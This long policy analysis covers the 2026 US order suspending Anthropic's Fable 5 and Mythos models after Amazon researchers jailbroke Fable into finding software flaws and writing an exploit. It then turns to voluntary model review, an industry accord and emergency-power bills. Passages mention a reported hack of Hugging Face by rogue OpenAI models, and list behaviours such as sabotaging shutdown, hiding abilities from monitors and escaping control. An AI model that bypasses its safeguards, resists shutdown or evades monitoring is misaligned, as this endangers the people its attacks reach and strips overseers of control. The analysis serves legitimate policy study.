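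An internet company can usually tell which country a user is in, but not the user's citizenship. If Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad, a French student in New York would still have had access, and the order covered her too. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to check the citizenship or green card of every user. It had no reliable way to do that in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

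The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic had not verified its users' nationality. A developer that had done so could have obeyed the same letter and kept its American business. But at 1 p.m. officials had also asked for a complete withdrawal. Export-control law gave them no direct way to order one, but a license requirement that the company could not meet had the same effect.

### What the jailbreak could do

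Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, says they did this mainly by asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. It describes the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's fuller account on June 30 added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

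Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If those results are right, a Chinese military hacker could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

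The administration took a much more serious view. Rozenshtein reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic tested only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable, and a more determined attacker might get more. Fable is Mythos behind a set of filters, and officials could reasonably worry that someone would find a way to get more past them. Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique had got past them only within that margin. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic conceded that someone probably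 would eventually.

Anthropic has the stronger case about the jailbreak itself, judging by the public evidence. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has published no test results of its own.

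The order may also have had causes other than the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

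### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the company refused because it cared more about keeping a consumer product on sale than about safety. Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic's side says it had no warning before Friday that the government saw a threat, and that the 1 p.m. caller would not say what the threat was. The company spent the afternoon arguing that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things.

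These accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Officials asked for a withdrawal, and Anthropic kept Fable online until the letter came. Anthropic could hardly have repaired the safeguards in 90 minutes, since the new classifier that accompanied Fable's return took more than two weeks of work with the government. But it could have paused access that afternoon, as it did that night. Whether it should have done so depends largely on how much officials told it about the danger, which is what the two sides disagree about most.

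### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one section each of the Export Control Reform Act and the export regulations, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Section 4817(b)(1) of the statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies, which officials are supposed to identify through an interagency process with public comment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed this process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. In their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked twelve questions and requested answers by June 26.

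The models had been public for three days, so there had been no time for a comment period about them. The government could cite its 2018 request for comments on several broad fields of emerging technology, including AI, but a request about a whole field does not identify a particular technology in it.

The regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), avoids that problem. It lets Commerce require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to or serve the purposes of military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis, but the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a license for every foreign person. The Harvard Law Review notes that the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would assist.

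The government could answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales, and that a Chinese spy would open an account in Singapore under a false name. That is a good reason to control access from countries beyond China and Russia, but a weak one for locking out a Canadian engineer who works in Anthropic's office.

Both provisions also apply only to items that the regulations cover. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name the other item. Calling the model software would avoid that problem, but the government might then have no power over foreigners inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

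### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Paris sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the server and only the answer goes to France. BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 put that kind of remote use outside export controls, and they are still on its website, as Mayer Brown notes. The Remote Access Security Act, which would change this, has not become law.

A prompt might still count as an export if the answer "released" the technology inside the model. The best argument for this is distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review argues in response that the regulations do not treat giving someone object code in the United States as a release, even though a skilled programmer can work back from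 it to the source code. The distillation argument would also be much weaker against a customer who sends ten questions than against one who sends ten million.

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not cover chatbot users, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. On that reading, Anthropic had to keep the weights away from foreigners but could have left Fable running for everyone. Lutnick evidently meant to cover use as well, because in a later letter he wrote of permitting trusted partners to "access" Mythos. Anthropic's executives would have risked prison if the company had relied on the drafting error to keep Fable running.

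The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on section 734.7, which exempts published software. This defense seems weak because Anthropic gave the public Fable's answers but kept its weights secret, and it gave Mythos only to selected partners. The defense also undermines the better argument that letting people use a model does not release it. If letting people use Fable amounts to publishing it, then use looks very much like a release, and the government needs to prove a release.

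Rozenshtein proposed a different theory for the government, that the answers themselves are controlled technology. An answer might be information necessary to develop or use a regulated item, such as software for cyberattacks. The user plainly receives the answer, so there is no dispute that a release occurred. This theory fits the danger that worried officials, but it covers only dangerous answers. Someone in Lyon who asks Fable for a soup recipe receives nothing that the government controls. To justify cutting that person off too, the government would have to show that the filters could not reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which is the factual point in dispute.

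The theory has other problems. Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, and nobody can predict what an answer will contain. BIS's existing rules on hacking tools also exempt some technology that people share to report or fix security flaws, and the Amazon researchers had asked Fable to find and fix flaws.

On June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible. The letter's text made the government's position look worse. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The government could have defended a license requirement for copying the weights abroad fairly easily, but its position on remote use, the part that mattered to the public, was much weaker.

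### The case for acting first

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), an export lawyer describes the government as taking the cautious position of stopping the export first and judging the technical merits later. A hosted model suits this approach because the company can switch it back on, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or recover knowledge that has spread.

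Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two ways to decide when a model is dangerous enough to control. Officials could ask whether it adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could control any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's eight-model test is a strong defense under the first approach but nearly irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second approach too easily, because proof that an ability is new may arrive too late. He also suspects that agencies will gradually adopt it because it is simpler to administer. But almost every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the second approach would let officials withdraw nearly any frontier model.

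The argument for acting first justifies a pause of a few days better than an eighteen-day one. By the second week, officials had met Anthropic's engineers and had time to run their own tests, while the harm from the ban kept growing. Security teams that had been using Mythos to repair software had lost access to it. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Gizmodo reported that Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

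The order was also hard to justify as a safety measure because it applied only to Anthropic, which the administration was already fighting in court. Just Security noted that the government had not explained why it singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by celebrating the order online. The claim that only Mythos crossed a dangerous threshold would explain why the order targeted one company if the jailbreak had given users Mythos's full abilities, but the government has published no evidence that it did.

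### The settlement

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington within two days of the shutdown, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. The letter left the restrictions on Fable in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

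A third letter, on June 30, ended the license requirement for both models. Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. He kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, Baran reported. Fable returned worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) called this the start of a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable's new classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests than before.

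The settlement did not tell other developers which test results would bring a similar letter. In an August 3 letter from the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators were still asking the administration for its standards, its legal authority and a way for companies to appeal. They warned that customers who could not predict when a model might become unavailable would turn to Chinese models, and noted that a blacklisted Chinese laboratory's stock had roughly doubled after the shutdown. One stock's rise is weak evidence of a lasting shift, but a hospital choosing software does have reason to consider whether it could suddenly lose access.

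### The under secretary's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 to discuss the bureau's budget. His prepared statement in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026) did not mention the Anthropic order, but members asked about it.

Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI but did not say what it had found.

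He also said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. That may well be true of a letter under the military intelligence rule, but section 4817 requires an interagency process to identify the technology, so his answer does not help the government under that section.

Kessler told one member that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the president's voluntary review process. The order, which began as a response to one jailbreak, had become a warning to every developer. Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, Kessler replied, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

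### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic never sued over the letter. It was negotiating for its products' return, had filed to sell shares to the public, and was already in court with the Pentagon. Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its legal software on Fable, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export-control law and other statutes, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which Congress had exempted from such controls.

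Legion was a fairly good plaintiff because it had employees in Canada whom the letter covered directly. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut off most American customers.

The government lifted the order seven days after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Legion might have been able to continue, because defendants usually cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping what they were doing if they remain free to start again, and Lutnick had expressly kept that freedom. But a small company that has its software back has little reason to pay for a test case. Neither the government nor the next company to receive such a letter will have a ruling to rely on.

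### If Anthropic had refused

If another developer got the same letter, kept its model online and announced that answering prompts is not an export, Commerce could not shut the model down itself. It could ask a judge for an injunction, but the judge would have to consider the legal questions that the settlement avoided. It could seek to prosecute the executives, but prosecutors would have to prove a willful violation, and the defense would cite three BIS opinions about remote use. Letters to the developer's cloud providers might work faster, because those companies would have little reason to risk penalties for a customer, but this would not work against a developer with its own data centers. Anthropic complied within hours, so the June order provides no evidence of how well any of these options would work.

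The order is also poor evidence of how a similar order would affect a model still in training. Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to stop developing models or to delete any weights, and the company launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the controls ended. The letter kept foreign engineers away from Mythos for two weeks, which might slow a training run, but their American colleagues could keep working. Much of the pressure on Anthropic came from customers who had lost a product, and an order covering an unreleased model would not create that pressure.

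The withdrawal worked because Fable's weights were on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. If the company had posted the weights online on June 9, people would have had three days to copy them before the letter arrived, and the exemption for published software would have been a strong defense. The order also did not affect Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that had produced the same exploit in Anthropic's tests.

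## From voluntary review to informal licensing, June to December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary review of powerful AI models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI held back the general release of a new model at the government's request. Critics now describe the review as a licensing system that Congress never authorized. In a crisis, the review could give a president earlier warning and people to call, but no new power over a company that refuses to cooperate.

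### Executive Order 14409

On May 5, 2026, the government announced that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI early access to unreleased models for testing, according to the accounting firm EY. Some officials wanted to go further. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to a commentary in Just Security. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an early outline of Trump's order would have given the government 90 days with each model. Trump called off a signing event planned for May 21 because he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China, Newsday reported. He signed a milder order on June 2 without a ceremony.

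The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The tests measure only cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen.

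Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no date for public release.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress considers the June letter to Anthropic a stark contradiction of this promise. The letter did reverse policy, but it is legally compatible with the disclaimer. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export-control law. A developer could not enforce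 the disclaimer anyway, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the cost of saying no

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. On June 26, while Anthropic's Fable was still offline, OpenAI instead released the model to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited preview, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the government. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

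OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it had just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market. Suppose a developer loses $20 million in sales for each day it delays a new model. Most of the government's 30 days overlap with the company's own testing, so the review adds five days and costs $100 million. If the company skips the review, it estimates a one-in-four chance that the Commerce Department will send a letter that takes the model offline for 18 days. The shutdown would cost $360 million in sales, plus perhaps $240 million from customers who leave for good, for a total of $600 million. Skipping the review therefore has an expected loss of $150 million, which is more than the review costs, so the company submits its model even though it probably wouldn't get a letter if it skipped the review.

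The letter can influence developers even if it is unlawful. When a company complies in advance, no judge has a reason to decide whether answering a prompt is an export, so a power with a weak legal basis can remain effective for years. The government can also pressure companies by withholding contracts. TechTarget doubted that review would be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or hope to.

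A developer could argue in court that officials had used an unlawful threat to suppress speech. Its best evidence might be the warning in Kessler's July testimony. But it would be suing the officials who were deciding when its next model could go on sale.

### Is it a license?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that separate steps, none of which created a licensing system alone, together amount to one because the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the shutdown of Fable "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release and without an agreed threshold.

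The GPT-5.6 launch is good evidence for Conner's view, since OpenAI asked for approval and waited until officials gave it. VandeHei's later report that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models is stronger evidence, although he did not name the models. But the review is not a real license requirement, because releasing an unreviewed model is still legal, at least until the government finds another law it can use to stop the release.

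Conner worries most about favoritism. He points out that officials could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic one, or delay a company whose competitor the president had invested in. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but a secret process would make it hard for outsiders to find out if it had.

The Just Security commentary that recalled Hassett's proposal made nearly the opposite complaint, criticizing the administration for not making the review binding. It praised the classified tests as a foundation for compulsory review. Both criticisms can be right, because the government can delay a company that depends on its goodwill but may have no lawful way to stop other companies.

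### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework around its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Three people familiar with the policy said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

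In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

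In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release and keep some test details secret, but she wants developers to know in advance which abilities will trigger a review. Export-control officials long did this with encryption, publishing the key lengths that required a license but keeping their assessment methods classified.

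De Mooy also asks what happens when the 30 days run out. Suppose government testers find on day 29 that a model can take over hospital networks, and the developer wants to release it to its partners on day 31. The order neither lets officials extend the review nor gives the developer a right to release the model. She proposes making release the default, so officials who wanted more time would have to name a law that allowed a delay.

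De Mooy also questions how organizations get early access. About 100 had it in August, but the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. She wants rejected developers to get written reasons and an appeal to another authority. She also wants annual statistics on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided, which officials could publish without revealing how to use a model for hacking.

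### Benton Heath's criticism

The law professor Benton Heath had predicted some of these problems on June 8, four days before the letter to Anthropic. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, he argued that the order replaced public rulemaking and judicial review with the discretion of officials who negotiate privately with a few companies. He thought courts would quickly block a compulsory system that had no plausible basis in a statute, but a voluntary one avoids that test.

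Heath noticed that the order never defines "trusted partner" or limits how long early access can last, so the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to chosen partners indefinitely. In his view, the leading companies might welcome this, because they could help write the rules and use the government's approval to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He cited the law firm A&O Shearman, which was already urging companies to approach agencies early and seek to become trusted partners.

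Later events support his point about discretion better than his account of the companies' motives. OpenAI complained publicly about its limited launch, and Anthropic lost its newest products for more than two weeks. Neither company seems to have enjoyed a protected market, although established developers could still benefit if the process later proved harder for newcomers. GPT-5.6 was also limited to a selected group for only 12 days before the administration approved a wider launch.

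### The "super intelligence" order and accord

On September 29, Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order making "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers usually reserve that term for systems far more capable than people, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that Trump uses it for AI in general. The renaming gave agencies no new authority over developers.

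The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that companies should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use, including its cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
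- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

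None of the four layers provides for an emergency halt. The closest is the commitment to fix problems that the controls or auditors find. A board might decide that fixing a problem required stopping a training run, but that would be the board's decision. The auditors report to the company's directors, so a president might not hear about an alarming report unless someone at the company chose to share it.

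Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company faces no legal penalty for ignoring it. Officials can still cite the companies' promise, as Clayton did over the cryptography findings.

### The administration's answer

The administration says it is cooperating with companies, not licensing them. When Trump signed the June order, the White House described it as a way for developers to share models voluntarily. At the September event, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves.

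This is an accurate account of what the June order and the accord require. An informal process can also move faster than a regulation, which matters when a new model may be outdated within months. But the account does not explain why OpenAI needed a green light, and Kessler's testimony makes it hard to believe that companies can decline without consequences. The administration could answer much of the criticism by publishing the framework with the test details removed.

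### What a president would gain in a crisis

The review's main benefit is that officials get to know a model before its release. If the model in case 2 had gone through the review, government testers might have spent weeks with it before anyone discovered the flaw in its safeguards. They could then have judged a report of the flaw faster than officials who had never used the model, and they would have known which engineers to call. But officials who know about a release in advance may still not raise their concerns in time, and by Anthropic's account they did not do so with Fable.

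A limited preview would help more. If only 100 known organizations have a model, the developer can cut them off quickly without having to work out the citizenship of millions of users. It can also withdraw access from one suspicious organization and leave the others alone.

In case 1, the review may never begin, because the 30 days come before a planned release and a company that keeps a model for its own staff has no release date. The company can ask the government to assess a model during training but does not have to. The accord covers training, so an internal team or outside auditor might notice a dangerous model before the government would, but the company could still refuse to stop the run.

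Review before release could matter most for open-weight models, as in case 3, but the framework exempts them, according to Dahlkamp and colleagues' sources. Their report noted that open models did not yet match the best American models, but Kimi K2.7 had already produced the same exploit as Fable in Anthropic's June tests. Chinese developers are not obliged to submit their models, and none signed the accord.

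Another gap De Mooy identifies is that the review examines one model at a time. An attacker could combine many copies of a model with hacking tools and stolen passwords, and the resulting system might do things that the model didn't do in the government's tests.

If a developer refuses to submit a model or delay its release, officials must rely on the older powers. Most of these would give them little leverage over a small company with no federal contracts or foreign customers. Such a company could release its model before the government had found a law that applied.

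## Proposals for an explicit emergency power over AI, and the case against one

Congress could pass a law that lets officials stop a dangerous AI model directly, so a president wouldn't have to search for an older law to use. Lawmakers, an AI company and a policy institute proposed versions of this power in 2026. The most detailed version, in a House bill called the FRONTIER Act, would cover a training run inside a company as well as a public release. None had become law by December 5. Such a law could be faster to use and easier to defend in court than any power a president has now. But every later president would have it too, so a good law would need to give someone outside the administration a quick way to overrule its use.

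### What two surveys concluded in 2024

In July 2024, the Institute for Law & AI ranked existing laws by their usefulness for tracking and licensing AI chips and the training and release of frontier models. It put the Defense Production Act (DPA) first, followed by export controls, emergency powers such as IEEPA, conditions on federal funding, and consumer protection law. It said that, in short, these laws could not support a complete system of oversight.

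Events since then have supported that answer better than the ranking. The DPA has been used only to impose a short-lived reporting duty and to make a threat. The institute thought presidents would remain hesitant to use the act aggressively, but the Pentagon was not hesitant in February 2026. It was export controls that took a model offline. The institute had predicted new uses of export controls, but its examples involved developers releasing models or publishing weights, not customers querying a model.

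It also imagined a president using federal contracts to make developers adopt safety practices. In 2026 the Pentagon instead tried to use a contract to make a developer drop its restrictions. The institute thought courts would probably let the government forbid contractors to deal with companies that rejected its safety conditions. That looks optimistic after Judge Lin's ruling against Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic, although courts might be more likely to uphold a properly drafted contract rule than a boycott announced on social media.

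One law on the list, the Federal Trade Commission Act, would cover an American company with no foreign ties. It lets the commission act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the commission has reached settlements that made companies delete models built with illegally collected data. The commission might argue that releasing a model without reasonable safety measures is unfair to consumers. But it would have to negotiate a settlement or persuade a judge, and it has little experience with weapons or national security.

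Shaw, Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues were more hopeful about existing law in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, a 2024 report copublished by the Center for American Progress. They suggested that IEEPA might cover an American model that depends on foreign-made chips, because the threat could then have a foreign source. This argument was always weak, since a chip's origin does not make a model dangerous, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling has made courts less likely to accept it.

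A better proposal was an emergency plan in which the National Security Council would decide in advance which AI dangers justified emergency action and which powers the president would use. One possible danger was a market crash caused by trading algorithms all selling the same asset at once. The Justice Department would publish an opinion on the plan's legality, and the White House would share as much of the plan as possible with Congress and the public.

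Officials showed no sign of following such a plan when they confronted Anthropic in June 2026. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* criticized the lack of one. A plan would have made the episode more orderly, but it could not have given officials a power that Congress had never granted.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the discussion draft, dated June 2, 2026. It ran to nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards.

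On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the rules on frontier models as a separate bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, describes it as mainly about visibility, but "with a big stick attached". The bill went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

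Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by helping someone develop or release certain weapons, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

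The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The secretary could skip the warning if the danger left no time for one, but would have to explain why in writing. A final order would require the full written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding. Each order would have to state what would end it. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

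The June order against Fable would have been hard to justify under this definition, since the few minor flaws and one exploit that Anthropic described fall far short of $1 billion in damage. But Anthropic's evidence that other models could do the same might have helped it less than expected, because the bill excludes the risk from already public information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". An answer from Kimi K2.7 would not count as such a source. Anthropic could reply that the weapons clause covers only "assistance that is not publicly available", and that anyone can get help from Kimi.

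Section 8 would also take powers away from the president. It would be the "exclusive means" for anyone in the executive branch to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president who used an export-control letter for that purpose would be defying Congress, and Jackson considered presidential power weakest in that situation. Officials could still send a letter for another reason, such as keeping a model from Chinese military intelligence, and the company would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

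The exclusivity clause may be too broad. If a developer's AI system attacked the power grid from a Virginia data center, the developer could argue that the clause prevented the energy secretary from using the Federal Power Act to order the data center to shut down. Congress could avoid this by exempting emergency orders that respond to an attack in progress.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill for a different emergency power (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026)). Their bill followed the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models (Washington Examiner, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). In August, Lieu said on CNBC that Congress needed to pass the bill by the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu,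 *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Congress had not passed it by December 5.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make large AI companies maintain the technical ability to shut down their models and cut off users. The homeland security secretary could order them to use it after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Some behavior would count even if it caused no damage, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its abilities from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

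The bill applies only after an incident has happened, so it is a poor fit for case 2, in which a tester shows that a public model will produce cyberattacks on request. The secretary might have to wait until someone used such an attack. The bill does encourage rules for steps that would do less harm than a blackout, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving a hospital to an earlier version.

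### Compulsory testing and an outright ban

Two other bills would restrict dangerous models without creating an emergency power. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, data or weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. A company that took part could still release a model that did badly on the tests. The bill has not become law.

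Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Officials could act against a prohibited system without first finding that an emergency existed. The drawback is that Congress would have to describe such systems in advance. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill would cover existing technology. The bill has not become law either, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

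All these bills will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Amodei's and Maldonado's proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. The paper appeared on June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Outside evaluators would test a model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI had published a plan eight days before Anthropic's, but the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

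Under a framework published by Anthropic (2026), an agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, block its next releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. One optional limit would bar the agency from relying on its own view of the danger. Another would require it to ask a court for these penalties, though in an emergency it might impose them first, and they would lapse after a set period unless a court approved them.

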